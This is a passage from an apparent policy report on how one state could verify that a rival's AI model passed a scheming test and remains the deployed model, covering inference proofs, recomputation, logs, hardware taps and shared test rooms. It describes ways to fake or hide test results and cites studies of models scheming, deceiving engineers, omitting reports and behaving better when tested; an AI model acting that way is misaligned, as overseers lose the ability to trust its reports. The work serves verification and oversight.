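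| System | Largest model reported | Proving speed |
|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | nanoGPT, 250,000 weights | 46 minutes per token |
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion weights | Under 15 minutes per answer |
| zkGPT, 2025 | GPT-2 | About 22 seconds per proof |
| FlashProve, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | About 110 tokens a second |
| Sable, 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion weights | About 44 tokens a second |

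Pogorelec (2026) reports the other requirements in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, is done once per model, and covers about 16 million requests. A proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. Proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested.

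Solberg puts Sable's cost at 41 to 50 times that of running the model, or 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. Sable took 398 seconds on one GPU for a text of 16,384 tokens. At that rate, all 400 shifts of T would take 54 hours and cost about $130. Even if M were ten times as large and the cost rose in proportion, A would pay about $1,300. South and colleagues point out that the proof can be generated after the answer, so M could run at normal speed during the test.

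### What the fastest proofs do not cover

Neither of the two fastest systems would give B everything it needs. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the one most likely to follow a given text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, says that FlashProve does not check how a model chooses at random among likely words. Solberg also says that a reply cut short passes as a complete, shorter one, which would let A end a transcript just before M lied to the engineers.

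Sable proves the whole reply, including the random choices and the point at which the model stops. But its main proof is not zero-knowledge, so each proof reveals a little about the computation, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights. T would need only a few hundred, but A would probably refuse to give a rival even a small part of M. Solberg recommends the current version for models whose weights are already public.

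Both systems also prove the computation of a slightly different model from the original. Models normally calculate with rounded decimals, and the results can vary from run to run. The proofs need exact arithmetic, so the developers convert the model to use whole numbers. In Solberg's tests, the converted Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions. If positions were independent, the two would agree on 20 tokens in a row only about 5 per cent of the time, so their transcripts would soon diverge.

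The converted model is nearly as capable as the original, scoring 1.4 percentage points lower on a general knowledge test. But as with a compressed model, B could not assume that it deceives people as often as the original does. A could remove this doubt by using the converted model in the control rooms too, though it would run more slowly. When serving 32 requests at once, Solberg's converted model produced 79 per cent as many tokens per second as a common compressed version.

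*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a separate project by an independent researcher, leaves the model's ordinary arithmetic unchanged. Its proof covers a random sample of the computation and accepts small rounding differences. But under the default settings, a provider could replace just under half the tokens of every response and still pass. Song chose these settings to catch companies that secretly use a cheaper model, which would change most of the computation. In a scheming test, one altered word could turn an admission into a clean report. Tightening the threshold to 10 per cent of tokens makes the proof take 6.6 times as much computation and would still let A change almost 2,000 tokens in a 20,000-token shift.

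### What A could hide behind a valid proof

Even a perfect proof would show only that the committed weights produced the given answers to the given inputs. South and colleagues write that an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

The proof also hides only A's weights, not B's questions. A must see the questions to run M on them, so B can use them only once. B should send them only after A has committed to the weights, so that A cannot train M on them first.

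A could still hide unfavourable runs. A model usually chooses each word at random from several likely ones, and a number called the seed determines these choices. If A picks the seeds, it can repeat a shift until M behaves well and prove only that run. If M fails one shift in 20, it would fail about 20 of the 400 the first time. A second attempt at those 20 would leave about one failure, and after a third, A would probably have 400 genuine proofs of runs in which M behaved well.

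B can prevent this by supplying the seeds with the questions. Each question then has exactly one correct transcript, so A gains nothing by repeating the question. Sable similarly derives its seed from a number that the client sends.

The replies from the simulated control room need the same care because they are inputs to M's proof, and Song's guarantee explicitly does not cover whether tool outputs are true. If a publicly available model plays the engineers, B can run its own copy with an agreed seed and confirm that A hasn't changed their replies.

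An agreement should also include a rule for missing proofs. Song points out that when a provider serves a model with ordinary arithmetic but proves a whole-number version, the two versions sometimes give different outputs. Even an honest provider then cannot prove the output it served. If A reported such a mismatch in shift 212, B could not tell whether A was hiding a failure. The safest rule would be to count every unproved shift as failed, which would also encourage A to use the whole-number version from the start.

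### Running the test again

Recomputation needs less mathematics. During T, A records every input and output, the seeds and the settings, and gives B a fingerprint of the complete log. A trusted machine then loads M and checks whether it would have produced the logged outputs from the logged inputs. This can be faster than the original run because the machine has the whole transcript and can process many tokens in parallel.

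Someone has to run M again, though, and they need the weights to do it. Song notes that existing methods work well when the checker has the weights, the full text and the seed. B will never have the weights, so the machine that reruns M would have to be at a site that both states watch.

The seed leaves A very little freedom. Suppose M gives "report" a 70 per cent chance of being the next word, "omit" 20 per cent and other words 10 per cent. The software uses the seed to draw a number between 0 and 1. It writes "report" if the number is below 0.7 and "omit" if it is between 0.7 and 0.9. If the number is 0.83, M must write "omit". A log with "report" in that place would look normal without the seed, but the trusted machine can use the seed to detect that the word is wrong.

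Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues use the same idea to protect weights from theft. A thief inside a data centre could try to smuggle the weights out disguised as a model's answers. A checker could spot this by running the model again with the known seed, because the stolen data would be extremely unlikely to match the model's output.

### Why two honest runs can differ

Computers round numbers as they go, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, if a machine that keeps only three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000. Adding another 4 leaves it at 1,000. But if it first adds the two 4s and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010.

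A GPU splits each large sum into many parts. The order in which it combines them depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests it is handling, so rounding can differ between runs. The workshop summary *AViD Workshop 2026* mentions mixture-of-experts models, such as Llama 4 Maverick, as another cause of differences. These models send each token to only a few sections of the network. A tiny rounding difference can send a token to a different section, which may change the result much more than the rounding alone.

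Most of these differences don't change which word M writes. If another chip puts the border between "report" and "omit" at 0.7001 instead of 0.7000, the word changes only when the random number falls between the two, which happens on average once in 10,000 choices. But when a word changes, M may write something quite different from then on. The trusted machine can avoid this by reading the logged text and checking each word in turn, instead of writing its own transcript.

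If the borders move by 0.0001, an honest 20,000-token shift would contain about two mismatches, and the whole of T about 800. B therefore can't treat every mismatch as fraud. A might exploit this by changing a single decisive word and letting M continue from there, so that everything afterwards is genuine. To detect such a change, B should check the size of each mismatch. In the example, the random number was 0.83, far above the border of 0.7, and no plausible rounding error would explain "report". The change would go unnoticed only if the random number fell very close to the border.

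Prototypes can already distinguish rounding differences in honest runs from large changes to a model. Song's tolerance wrongly rejected none of 1.85 million blocks of matrix arithmetic across five models. By the earlier shortcut, the true rate of false alarms is probably below two per million, at least on similar hardware. When Song lowered the precision of all the matrix arithmetic, 68 per cent of it, weighted by the amount of computation, fell outside the tolerance. Activation-DiFR, which compares compressed records of a model's activations, could distinguish a model compressed to 4 bits per weight from the original almost perfectly after two output tokens.

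These results concern companies that swap in a cheaper model. A state that edits one sentence of a transcript leaves much less evidence, so B would want separate error rates for edits that small.

A and B could also prevent the differences by using identical chips and software that always adds numbers in the same order. DeepSeek and Thinking Machines Lab use such software to train models, and Thinking Machines reports a slowdown of about 5 per cent. B could then demand an exact match, and a single wrong word would prove an error or fraud.

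### How many runs B has to check

If recomputation is expensive, B might check only a random sample. Suppose A has falsified a fraction f of the transcripts, and B checks k of them. The chance of finding at least one false transcript is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 1 per cent of the transcripts are falsified, checking 300 at random gives B about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them, however long the log is. A must hand over the log's fingerprint before it learns which transcripts B will check, because otherwise A could correct those transcripts first.

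This works badly when a pass means no failures at all, because A may need to falsify only one transcript. Suppose M fails once in 1,000 runs and A replaces that run with a clean one. The formula assumes a log much longer than the sample, but the exact chance is easy to calculate here. If B checks k different runs out of the 1,000, its chance of finding the false one is k/1,000. Checking 300 runs gives B a 30 per cent chance, and it would have to check 950 for a 95 per cent chance.

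Sampling is much more likely to catch A if A would have to hide many failures to change the verdict. Suppose T allowed up to 10 failures in 1,000 runs and M had 30. A would have to falsify at least 20 transcripts, and 300 checks would catch at least one more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But B could hardly accept a test that allowed ten covert acts in a control room.

The simplest option for T is to recheck all 400 shifts word for word, which should take no more computation than running the test a second time. Sampling makes more sense for checks on deployed models, whose records would soon be far longer than T's.

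Sampled proofs have the same weakness. South and colleagues suggest that users could challenge a provider to prove selected answers, which would save a lot of computing. If A had to prove only 300 of 1,000 runs, it would again have a 70 per cent chance of hiding a single failure.

### Choosing between the two

| | Zero-knowledge proof | Recomputation |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | About 40 to 95 times the original run | At most about one more run |
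| Where the weights go | They stay with A | To a machine that both states trust |
| What B must trust | The mathematics and the checking program | The machine, its site and the log's inputs |
| Version of the model | Usually a whole-number conversion | The original |
| Long agent tasks | Sable has proved up to 16,384 tokens | Any length that M can handle |

B can examine a checking program much more easily than a data centre, and can write its own, but the program must match the mathematics. FlashProve exists as a paper, a protocol written for the Lean proof checker, and working code. Anthropic does not promise that all three agree, according to Pogorelec, and someone has to compare parts of them by hand. Small mistakes can matter. Sable's arithmetic starts again from zero at about 2.1 billion, so an equation can hold there and be false in ordinary arithmetic. Solberg had to limit the size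 of every number, because otherwise a dishonest prover could use this difference to change the computation.

Proofs are hard to produce for long tasks because a model compares each token with all the earlier ones. The work of making these comparisons grows with the square of the length, and it already made up about half of Sable's work at 16,384 tokens. Proving a million-token agent record would take one GPU nearly nine days at the same rate. It would also need much more memory, since the 16,384-token proof filled 72 of the GPU's 96 gigabytes. Running the model again on the same record would take roughly four or five hours.

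Wary partners would probably do better with recomputation if they can agree on a site, because it takes little computing and tests the model A actually uses. Rivals have more reason to want proofs, because A would not have to move M and B would not have to trust any of A's machines. But they would need one system that hides the weights and covers every word of a long transcript, and neither FlashProve nor Sable does both yet.

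Neither method covers computing that A doesn't declare. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) lists measures against undeclared computing as a separate requirement, alongside sampled recomputation and proofs. If B supplies the seeds and A has already committed to a model, A cannot improve its result by secretly repeating T. But before committing, A could have tested ten other models and chosen the one that behaved best.

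## Showing that the tested model is the one in use

A's proof, or a rerun of the test, can convince B that the model A committed to passed T, but the control rooms could still be running a different model.

### How the model in use can differ

A could swap the checkpoint after the test. Companies that sell access to models can save money by serving a cheaper model under the same name. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls this model substitution and notes that it can also happen for operational reasons, such as when a busy provider sends requests to a less loaded version.

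A could also train M further, perhaps to teach it about a new substation. Or A could leave the weights alone and rewrite M's instructions or give it new tools. Its engineers could also try out a newer internal model on night shifts without declaring it.

Such gaps appear even when the host is friendly. In April 2026 OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), UK AISI could not properly test the final configuration, so outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's claim that the problem was fixed. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* says Apollo tested a "representative final checkpoint" of GPT-5.5, which may differ from the version customers received.

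The control-room model's answers can reveal a swap, but less reliably when the substitute is a close relative of M, which A would probably choose. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a method for checking commercial models this way. It scores how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it, allows for legitimate differences in settings, and counts the answers that still look odd. In trials where another model secretly answered a tenth of 200 requests, the method almost always detected a model from a different family. When the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the detection rate ranged from 69 per cent down to zero, depending on the settings and on who was running the older release. B also couldn't run this check alone, because scoring the answers requires M's weights.

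### How much a small change matters

If small changes had only small effects on deception, B could ignore most of them. Several experiments suggest otherwise.

*SchemeArena* varied the instructions given to the same models one factor at a time. The models schemed in 22 to 32 per cent of runs without a long-term goal and in 74 to 81 per cent with one, such as making sure they stayed in use. These figures are probably inflated, because the researchers kept only scenarios in which at least one model had schemed when given a goal and a hint. The models are also old, but stronger goals had a similar effect on GPT-5 in Apollo's log test.

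*SchemeArena* found that scheming rose by about five percentage points when three commercial models were told that someone was monitoring their actions but not their reasoning. If A added a similar line to M's instructions after the test, even as a precaution, M might behave worse than the model that passed.

Further training can also have large effects. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, mixed a small amount of incorrect medical advice into ordinary training data for two small open models. They measured how often each model, under pressure, contradicted what it otherwise gave as fact. With 1 per cent bad data, one model's honesty score fell by 25 per cent and the other's by 8 per cent. General ability hardly changed in the mixtures where the researchers measured it, so A's routine quality checks might miss the problem. Results on a second test of deception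 were less consistent, and one model deceived slightly less after training with 5 per cent bad data than after training with none.

A could train M on harmless examples just before the test, pass, and then return to the earlier checkpoint. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that training GPT-4o on insecure code or on bad advice in a single field led it to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. For the model trained on insecure code, further training on 200 harmless examples was enough to remove the effect. The researchers mainly measured malicious answers, though, and scheming may be harder to remove.

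Changing a model can also affect some test results more than others. With Anthropic's permission, Apollo Research compared an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4 with the released version. The released model schemed half as often as the checkpoint when its instructions gave it no goal, but about as often when they pushed a goal strongly. B therefore can't rerun only the easy half of T after an update and assume that the other results still hold.

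### Committing before the test

A should start by listing everything that affects M's behaviour: the weights, instructions, tools, filters, settings and the software that runs the model. It computes a fingerprint of each item and gives B the fingerprints before seeing any questions. B could guess likely wordings of a short text, such as M's instructions, and see whether a fingerprint matched, so A should add a long secret random number to the text before computing its fingerprint. Some instructions change every night, such as the date or the weather forecast. For these, A can register a template that marks which parts may vary, and B should check that nobody could insert a new goal in those parts.

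The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies risks from advanced AI, has published a broader proposal by Cankaya. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* suggests that states give at least one independent body fingerprints of every checkpoint, during and after training, and of the intermediate training data and the scaffolds. The body would not hold the files themselves. States could use only models on an approved list, and passing a standard set of tests could be one condition for a model to be listed. The rule would also cover models that a developer uses only internally.

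Current practice differs most from this proposal on internal use. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of the company's safety targets, states that a senior official can, and usually will, allow temporary internal use of a new model before its alignment audit is complete. OpenAI describes an alignment evaluation for GPT-6 Astra that blocks internal use until the model has gone through it. Under Cankaya's rule, A would need a procedure like OpenAI's, and a foreign government would have to be able to check that A had followed it.

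B would still need evidence that a registered file came from the declared training run. Scher and Thiergart suggest rerunning part of the training and comparing the fingerprint of the resulting weights with the registered one. That could also reveal a checkpoint that A had altered before registering it.

### Logging every attempt

Commitments don't stop A from taking the test repeatedly and reporting only its best result. For an unsafe model that passes T one time in five, the chance of at least one pass grows quickly with the number of attempts:

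| Unlogged attempts | Chance of at least one pass to show |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 89% |
| 20 | 99% |

Suppose B initially thinks M is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and a safe model always passes. If A made only one attempt, a pass should lower B's estimate of the probability that M is unsafe from 50 to 17 per cent. If A made ten attempts and showed B one pass, the estimate should fall only to 47 per cent, even though the pass is genuine.

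With a complete log, the same ten attempts are strong evidence, because an unsafe model would pass all ten only about once in ten million times. B should send new shifts each time, because reusing the old ones would mostly repeat the old results, and the attempts would not be independent.

To make the log hard to edit, A can number the attempts and include in each entry the fingerprint of the previous entry. If B holds the latest fingerprint, A can't delete an earlier failure without breaking the chain. The log should also include attempts that A stopped partway through. Otherwise A could stop an attempt that was going badly, blame a power cut, and leave it out of the log.

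The log can't cover rehearsals that A held with its own imitation of T before committing. But a register of checkpoints would show how many candidates A had. If A registered 40 and submitted one, B could ask to test a few of the others, chosen at random. Large differences in test results between neighbouring checkpoints would suggest that A had picked one that did well by chance.

### Signing and checking what the model writes

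After the test, B needs to connect M's outputs in daily use to the registered files. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, Sharif proposes signing a model's weights, tying keys to particular running copies of the model, and signing every output with a record of its origin.

A signature prevents A from later changing or disowning a shift report, and it identifies the registered weights that should have produced the report. The signature alone doesn't show which model wrote the text, because A can sign anything if it controls the key. B can use a proof or recomputation to test whether the registered weights produced it.

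Anthropic is building a system of this kind for its own protection. In April 2026 it set a goal to build, by 30 September, a prototype of "provable inference" that would sign outputs so that they could be attributed to a specific set of weights. It was worried that sophisticated attackers might break in and modify its models after training. On 19 October Anthropic reported that the prototype ran on production systems and checked that outputs came from specific weights. It had also begun signing all text that passes through its models internally, which had already revealed one very rare, harmless fault. Anthropic now calls the project "inference verification", because methods other than proofs can provide the assurance it wants.

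Anthropic's update describes an internal safeguard, so a foreign inspector would still need a check that the company didn't control. But the project suggests that A may want much of this machinery anyway. *AViD Workshop 2026* makes the same point about insider threats, and says that proving which version of a model is running is feasible with current methods and commercially useful.

In Cankaya's design, which is still a working draft, devices on the data centre's network cables take fingerprints of all traffic, and B receives only the fingerprints. B later picks some at random, and A must load the original records for those into a sealed environment in A's own building. This environment reruns the work and reports whether the model was on the approved list. Since A has to keep the records, B can also recheck old ones with better software.

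Random checks are good at catching a lasting swap. If A replaced M halfway through the year, ten checks at random times that year would have a 99.9 per cent chance of including at least one shift after the swap. The same checks would almost always miss a swap lasting one shift, just as they would miss a single false transcript. A lasting swap is probably the greater danger, because A gains little from running a cheaper or more capable model for one night.

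The two states also have to agree in advance how to handle a mismatch. Cankaya warns that if B treats every technical fault as a violation, false alarms will soon destroy the agreement, but if A can blame every mismatch on a fault, the checks won't deter cheating. Anthropic's harmless fault shows that an honest host will have some mismatches to explain. Cankaya recommends testing the system beforehand to learn which faults are normal, then disclosing more and more about any mismatch until both sides can settle its cause.

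### When to test again

Scher and Thiergart suggest that secure records of each change could limit how far a model drifts between its test and its release. The difficulty is choosing what to measure. One bad example in a hundred was enough to make a model much less honest, so a limit on the amount of new training would not reliably limit the change in behaviour. B would do better to define which kinds of change require a new test:

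| Change after the test | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Any change to the weights, including compression | Full test with new questions |
| New goals, standing instructions or tools | Full test with new questions |
| New chips or serving software | Rerun old records, with a full test if the differences exceed normal rounding |
| Parts of the instructions that the template allows to vary | Log entry only |

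Some changes are urgent. If A discovers that hackers can take over M through one of its tools, it will want to remove the tool immediately. The agreement could allow such changes as long as A then repeats the test or returns to the approved version within a fixed period.

The fastest developers would need new tests often. Apollo's record of its GPT-5.5 assessment is dated 23 April 2026. Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 went live on 9 July, and The Next Web (2026) reported on 4 September that GPT-6 Astra had replaced it at the top of OpenAI's range. These dates are about eleven and eight weeks apart, not counting smaller updates that kept the same name. If A updated M every eight weeks and each test took two weeks, the version of M in use would be untested for a quarter of the time unless A held back each update until it passed.

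Testers may also have to rush. According to MindStudio, which sells tools for building AI agents, Apollo had roughly three days to test GPT-6 Astra. That is little time for a test that requires people to read the flagged transcripts.

A control room doesn't need the newest model, however. A could freeze M for a year, changing it only to fix serious faults. The pass would then stay current for longer and B would have much less work, but A would miss some improvements. Developers that use their own newest models for research would find a freeze much harder to accept.

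M's behavior can change even with the same weights and instructions if it keeps notes from one shift to the next. After six months, M could be working from thousands of pages that did not exist during the test. *SchemeArena* lists persistent memory as a subject for future tests. Until such tests exist, B could ask A to clear M's notes regularly or to run T with a copy of the real notes.

### Models that nobody registered

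A commitment lets B check a file against a list. It can't show that the list is complete, because a model that A never registered has no fingerprint to compare and no signed outputs to sample. If A must register every checkpoint from a training run, B may notice a gap in the series, but a separate run on undeclared computers would leave no gap. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), which proposes a way to record everything that enters and leaves a group of AI chips, explicitly excludes undeclared computers.

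Signatures can still support a claim about which models are used in one place. If the grid's equipment accepted only commands signed on behalf of a registered model, an undeclared model could not operate the switches directly, though an engineer could follow its advice. B would have to confirm that A had not bypassed this control.

A claim about all of A's models is much harder to check. Scher and Thiergart expect that intelligence agencies could notice some powerful models from their effects on the economy or the armed forces. They are less hopeful about models that a state uses only for cyber operations or for developing more AI. A register would list these models only if A entered them, so B would have to look for the computers that run them.

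## When the host state controls the hardware

B needs evidence that doesn't come from A's own chips, both to check the computers A has declared and to find any it hasn't. If A is a rival, it owns the chips and the building that houses them, and it employs the staff. B can still ask to attach instruments to the cables and power supply and to talk to the staff, and it can use its own intelligence services.

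### Six layers of evidence

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues sort the options into six layers. They think each layer, once fully developed, could verify an agreement largely by itself, so a state would have to defeat all six to cheat.

| Layer | Source of the evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Records that the chips make and sign | A rival may have designed the chips or tampered with them |
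| Network taps | Copies of data passing between machines | The most revealing taps need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Readings of power, temperature or electromagnetic signals | The readings are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who choose to report cheating | A small, loyal team may stay silent |
| Interviews | Staff who give something away by accident | Some people lie well |
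| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Each layer has to cover both the computing that A declares and any that it hides. A state that wanted to cheat would sensibly do so where B is least likely to catch it, so strong evidence about declared computers gives B little assurance if A can easily use hidden ones.

The layers are meant for projects that use thousands of chips for months. T is far smaller, so several of the layers are of limited use to B.

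### Cables, meters and memory

B would want taps on the machines that take T and on those that serve the control rooms. The taps in Cankaya's design send out fingerprints, which would let B tell if A later reworded a shift report. The fingerprints would not show whether M had schemed, and the taps would miss anything sent by another route.

The amount of data B must record depends on where it puts the taps. Data moves between AI chips at terabytes a second, over proprietary connections that would have to be redesigned to allow tapping. Links between servers carry around 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Cankaya would instead treat a group of chips as one unit and tap the link where text enters and leaves. The group could be as small as a few hundred chips for a model in use, but would need to be larger for training. This suits B well, because the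 text of all 400 shifts comes to only about 32 megabytes.

A could try to bypass the tap by sending text by radio or along the power lines. Cankaya thinks it would be much more realistic to keep such leaks below a few kilobits a second than to stop them completely. That limit would make large-scale secret use of the chips very hard. But even at one kilobit a second, A could send the text of a 20,000-token shift in about 11 minutes, and an order to switch off a monitoring program in far less time. So the taps couldn't rule out a second, hidden model helping to run the control rooms.

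Power meters show roughly how hard the chips are working. B could add up the work that A has declared and check whether it accounts for the electricity used. This is difficult because the same chip may achieve less than 1 per cent of its theoretical speed on one task and around 90 per cent on another. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's finding that the speed of training its Llama 3 model varied by 1 to 2 per cent between day and night. A could also claim to have run a harmless job more often than it did, and use the spare time for something else.

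Suppose A has 10,000 chips, and B can account for their work over 90 days to within 1 per cent. The unexplained part is 216,000 chip-hours. If one run of T takes 100 chips a full day, A could hide 90 rehearsals in that margin. Power readings are much better at revealing a large training run, such as one that produces M's replacement. *AViD Workshop 2026* points out that they are also easier for A to accept, because they are too coarse to give away many commercial secrets.

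B could also test what a machine has in its memory by filling all the space that M doesn't need with random numbers, then asking for some of them back within a tight deadline. If A had deleted the numbers to make room for another model, it would have to fetch them from elsewhere. The deadline can expose this because reading local memory takes about 100 nanoseconds, while fetching from another server takes 1,000 to 2,000. A machine that passes had no room for a second model at that moment, though A could load one later.

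This kind of memory challenge is still experimental. Cankaya knew of no demonstration in which a probe on the network could distinguish one server's memory from another's. At the May workshop, Mauricio Baker of RAND outlined a proposal to build on such challenges, which could let data centres avoid refitting their hardware.

Sealed enclosures would show whether anyone had opened a server or moved an instrument between inspections. But AI chips often break, and every repair means opening an enclosure. Harack and colleagues suggest that an inspector could watch each repair, but say more study is needed on how much this would slow the data centre down. Cankaya would use guards, cameras or other sensors as well as seals, because nobody knows everything a rival's best technicians can undo.

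### What people could tell B

Most of this equipment is far from ready, but Scher and Thiergart say human inspectors could begin immediately by counting chips and installing cameras to make sure no chips leave the building. For T, inspectors could follow the cable from the control room to a particular rack and confirm that the test ran on that rack, but they couldn't see which model was running on it.

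A's staff may know things that no instrument records. An engineer might know that A ran T nine times before the run it reported. An operator might have noticed that M leaves things out on quiet nights, though it never did so in T. The operator's evidence would be especially valuable because it bears on whether the test was sound, which taps and meters can't show.

Baker and colleagues propose that A regularly send relevant employees to an office that B guards. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so A could not tell who had reported something. The two states would agree beforehand on what B may ask, and employees could tell A if B's interviewers tried to learn trade secrets.

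Leaks are more likely to expose a faked test when many people share the secret. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. If each accomplice independently has a 1 per cent chance of talking, a secret shared by 300 people has about a 95 per cent chance of coming out. But five people might be enough to fake a test result, and their secret would have only about a 5 per cent chance of coming out. Automation could further reduce the number of people needed.

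The three reports disagree about how far states can rely on such evidence. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective. Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear. Harack and colleagues like how quickly states could set them up, but consider them less suitable as the main support for an agreement. Caution seems right for a fraud as small as one faked test. B should welcome a whistleblower, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that the test was genuine.

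### Looking for undeclared computers

Satellite images, electricity records and orders for specialised equipment can point to a hidden data centre. Harack and colleagues suggest comparing the sites A has declared with what B knows about A's power grid. B could learn sensitive details of the grid from the comparison, and A could learn how much B's spies had found out.

Scher and Thiergart would focus more on tracking chips than on searching for buildings. Few companies can make advanced chips, whereas a developer can spread a training run over many small sites. Baker and colleagues describe checking random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, though chips already in use would be harder to trace. State A could build an underwater data centre that satellites would miss, but it might have to hire one of the few companies with the experience, and someone there could reveal the project.

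All this is aimed at large projects, but a hidden model might need few chips. If M's weights take up two terabytes, they fill 25 chips, so perhaps 50 chips could run a model of that size for the control rooms. B is unlikely to find 50 chips hidden in a basement, but it has a better chance of finding the cable that connects them to the control room.

A may also admit to having some sites, especially military ones, but refuse to say where they are. Harack and colleagues suggest putting the computers in a shipping container. Both states would inspect and seal it, and A would then move it to a secret location while instruments inside kept sending readings. B might still locate the container by setting off an electromagnetic pulse or a minor earthquake and noting exactly when the instruments reacted. Shielding and less sensitive instruments could help, but the proposal remains speculative.

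### Whether today's chips are secure enough

| | Baker and colleagues | Harack and colleagues | Scher and Thiergart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present chips against a rival state | Probably not secure enough | Useful now, but possibly flawed | Possibly not secure enough |
| Quickest steps | Whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence | Devices outside the chips, perhaps in several months | Inspections, immediately |
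| Slowest steps | Possibly replacing millions of chips | New chip features, several years | Most methods, years of research |
| Computers that both states trust | Needed for some checks | Central to the design | "A tall order" |

Harack and colleagues, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, are the most hopeful. They think that with serious effort, states could verify rules about computing in data centres within a few years. They say states might be able to start quickly by using security features that some leading chips already have, but warn that a skilled state might find flaws.

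Baker and colleagues expect that many of those flaws can't be fixed, because nobody can redesign a chip after it is made. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the relevant technology. The attacks on enclaves published since autumn 2025 support the more pessimistic view, at least for a host that can open its own servers. Replacing four million chips, about as many as Nvidia shipped to data centres in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. A and B could start with the few chips that run M.

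Cankaya goes further and advises researchers to mostly stop trying to build complex chips that two rivals would both trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the traces of chemicals that control how its transistors conduct. This leaves the layout the same, and even an electron microscope would almost certainly miss it.

Devices outside the chip can have flaws too. One expert told Baker and colleagues that whenever researchers got hold of a dedicated security module, they broke it. But B can keep separate devices simple, choose their supplier and replace them without replacing A's AI chips. Harack and colleagues add that older factories could make many of them, perhaps with both states watching.

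A large agreement might need a tap or sensor for each of millions of chips. Cankaya's targets are for the equipment to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 per cent, and to take weeks or months to deploy. In May 2026, the workshop summary still described many of the methods as not ready for use at scale.

### A room that neither state can enter alone

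T needs little computing, so A and B could test M in a separate room and leave most of A's data centre alone. Both states would inspect and guard the room, and neither could enter it without the other. Harack and colleagues describe a neutral data centre of this kind. Cankaya's more detailed plan puts the room inside the host's facility, so M would never leave A's premises, even in encrypted form.

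A, B and a third party would each install a small group of computers that it trusts. The three groups together might fill only three racks. All three would receive the same data, and nothing would leave the room unless their results matched. If A's computers reported a pass when M had failed, B's would report a different result.

Both states still have to trust the parts that direct the data, so Cankaya keeps them simple. A splitter that copies a light signal can be little more than two fused strands of glass, which either side can examine under a microscope. Harack and colleagues propose that engineers from both states inspect equipment together, because if they took turns, each side would fear that the other had altered it.

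A test could then proceed as follows:

1. A registers fingerprints of M's weights, instructions and tools.
2. A loads the files, and all three groups of computers check them against the fingerprints.
3. B sends in its questions, the simulated control room and the grader through a link that carries data only one way.
4. M works through the 400 shifts. One group writes the transcripts and the other two check every word, allowing for differences in rounding.
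5. The computers compare their results and release only the counts that both states agreed on.
6. Both states watch while the computers erase everything.

During the release in step 5, B's computers could hide a message in the timing or strength of the signal. To prevent this, Cankaya proposes that A's equipment receive the result and retransmit it. A splitter would return a copy of the retransmission to B's computers, so they could check that A hadn't changed the result.

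B's computers could leak information even by causing a disagreement. A deliberately wrong result would make the release fail, and B would learn one bit from the failure. With a separate release for each shift, the computers could leak up to 400 bits. The two states would therefore have to limit how many faults they tolerate before they investigate.

Harack and colleagues describe a stricter way for weights to enter. As soon as training ends, the hardware locks the new model with two keys, one from each state. Neither state can use the model until the computers in the shared room have tested it, after which B gives A its key. B would then know that A had not used the model before the test. But B could withhold its key during an unrelated dispute, and A is unlikely to want a rival to have that power over a model its electricity grid needs.

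The same room could be used for Cankaya's random reruns of M's daily work. If A can't produce the records that match the fingerprints B picks, it fails the check outright.

For these reruns, B doesn't need to trust every powerful chip it uses. A small, simple computer can give such a chip the inputs but withhold the output that A recorded, so the chip can't copy that output to fake a match. This protection doesn't work when M takes a new test, because there is no earlier output to compare.

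Reruns could also help B judge what T shows about M's behavior in real shifts. An AI inspector in the room could check records of those shifts for omissions, and B could compare the omission rate with M's record in T. M might still behave well whenever it suspected a test, but at least its actions in these shifts would have had real consequences. The inspector would also need protection, since M could write text meant to mislead it.

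Erasing the weights is harder than deleting a file. B's computers have held M, and A's have held B's secret questions. The two states could overwrite the memory with random numbers and use memory challenges to confirm that nothing else remains. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a few hundred chips and hours for their built-in drives. Some drives keep spare space that ordinary overwriting may not reach, so it would be safer to destroy the drives or never let the computers leave.

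A might refuse all of this because it would have to put its unencrypted weights on a rival's computers. At one kilobit a second, a two-terabyte model would take about 500 years to leak, but a 5,000-character description of a valuable training method would take 40 seconds. Cankaya warns that even a few bits could matter in this room. B could also practise its attack on a copy of the room at home and use it only once it worked reliably.

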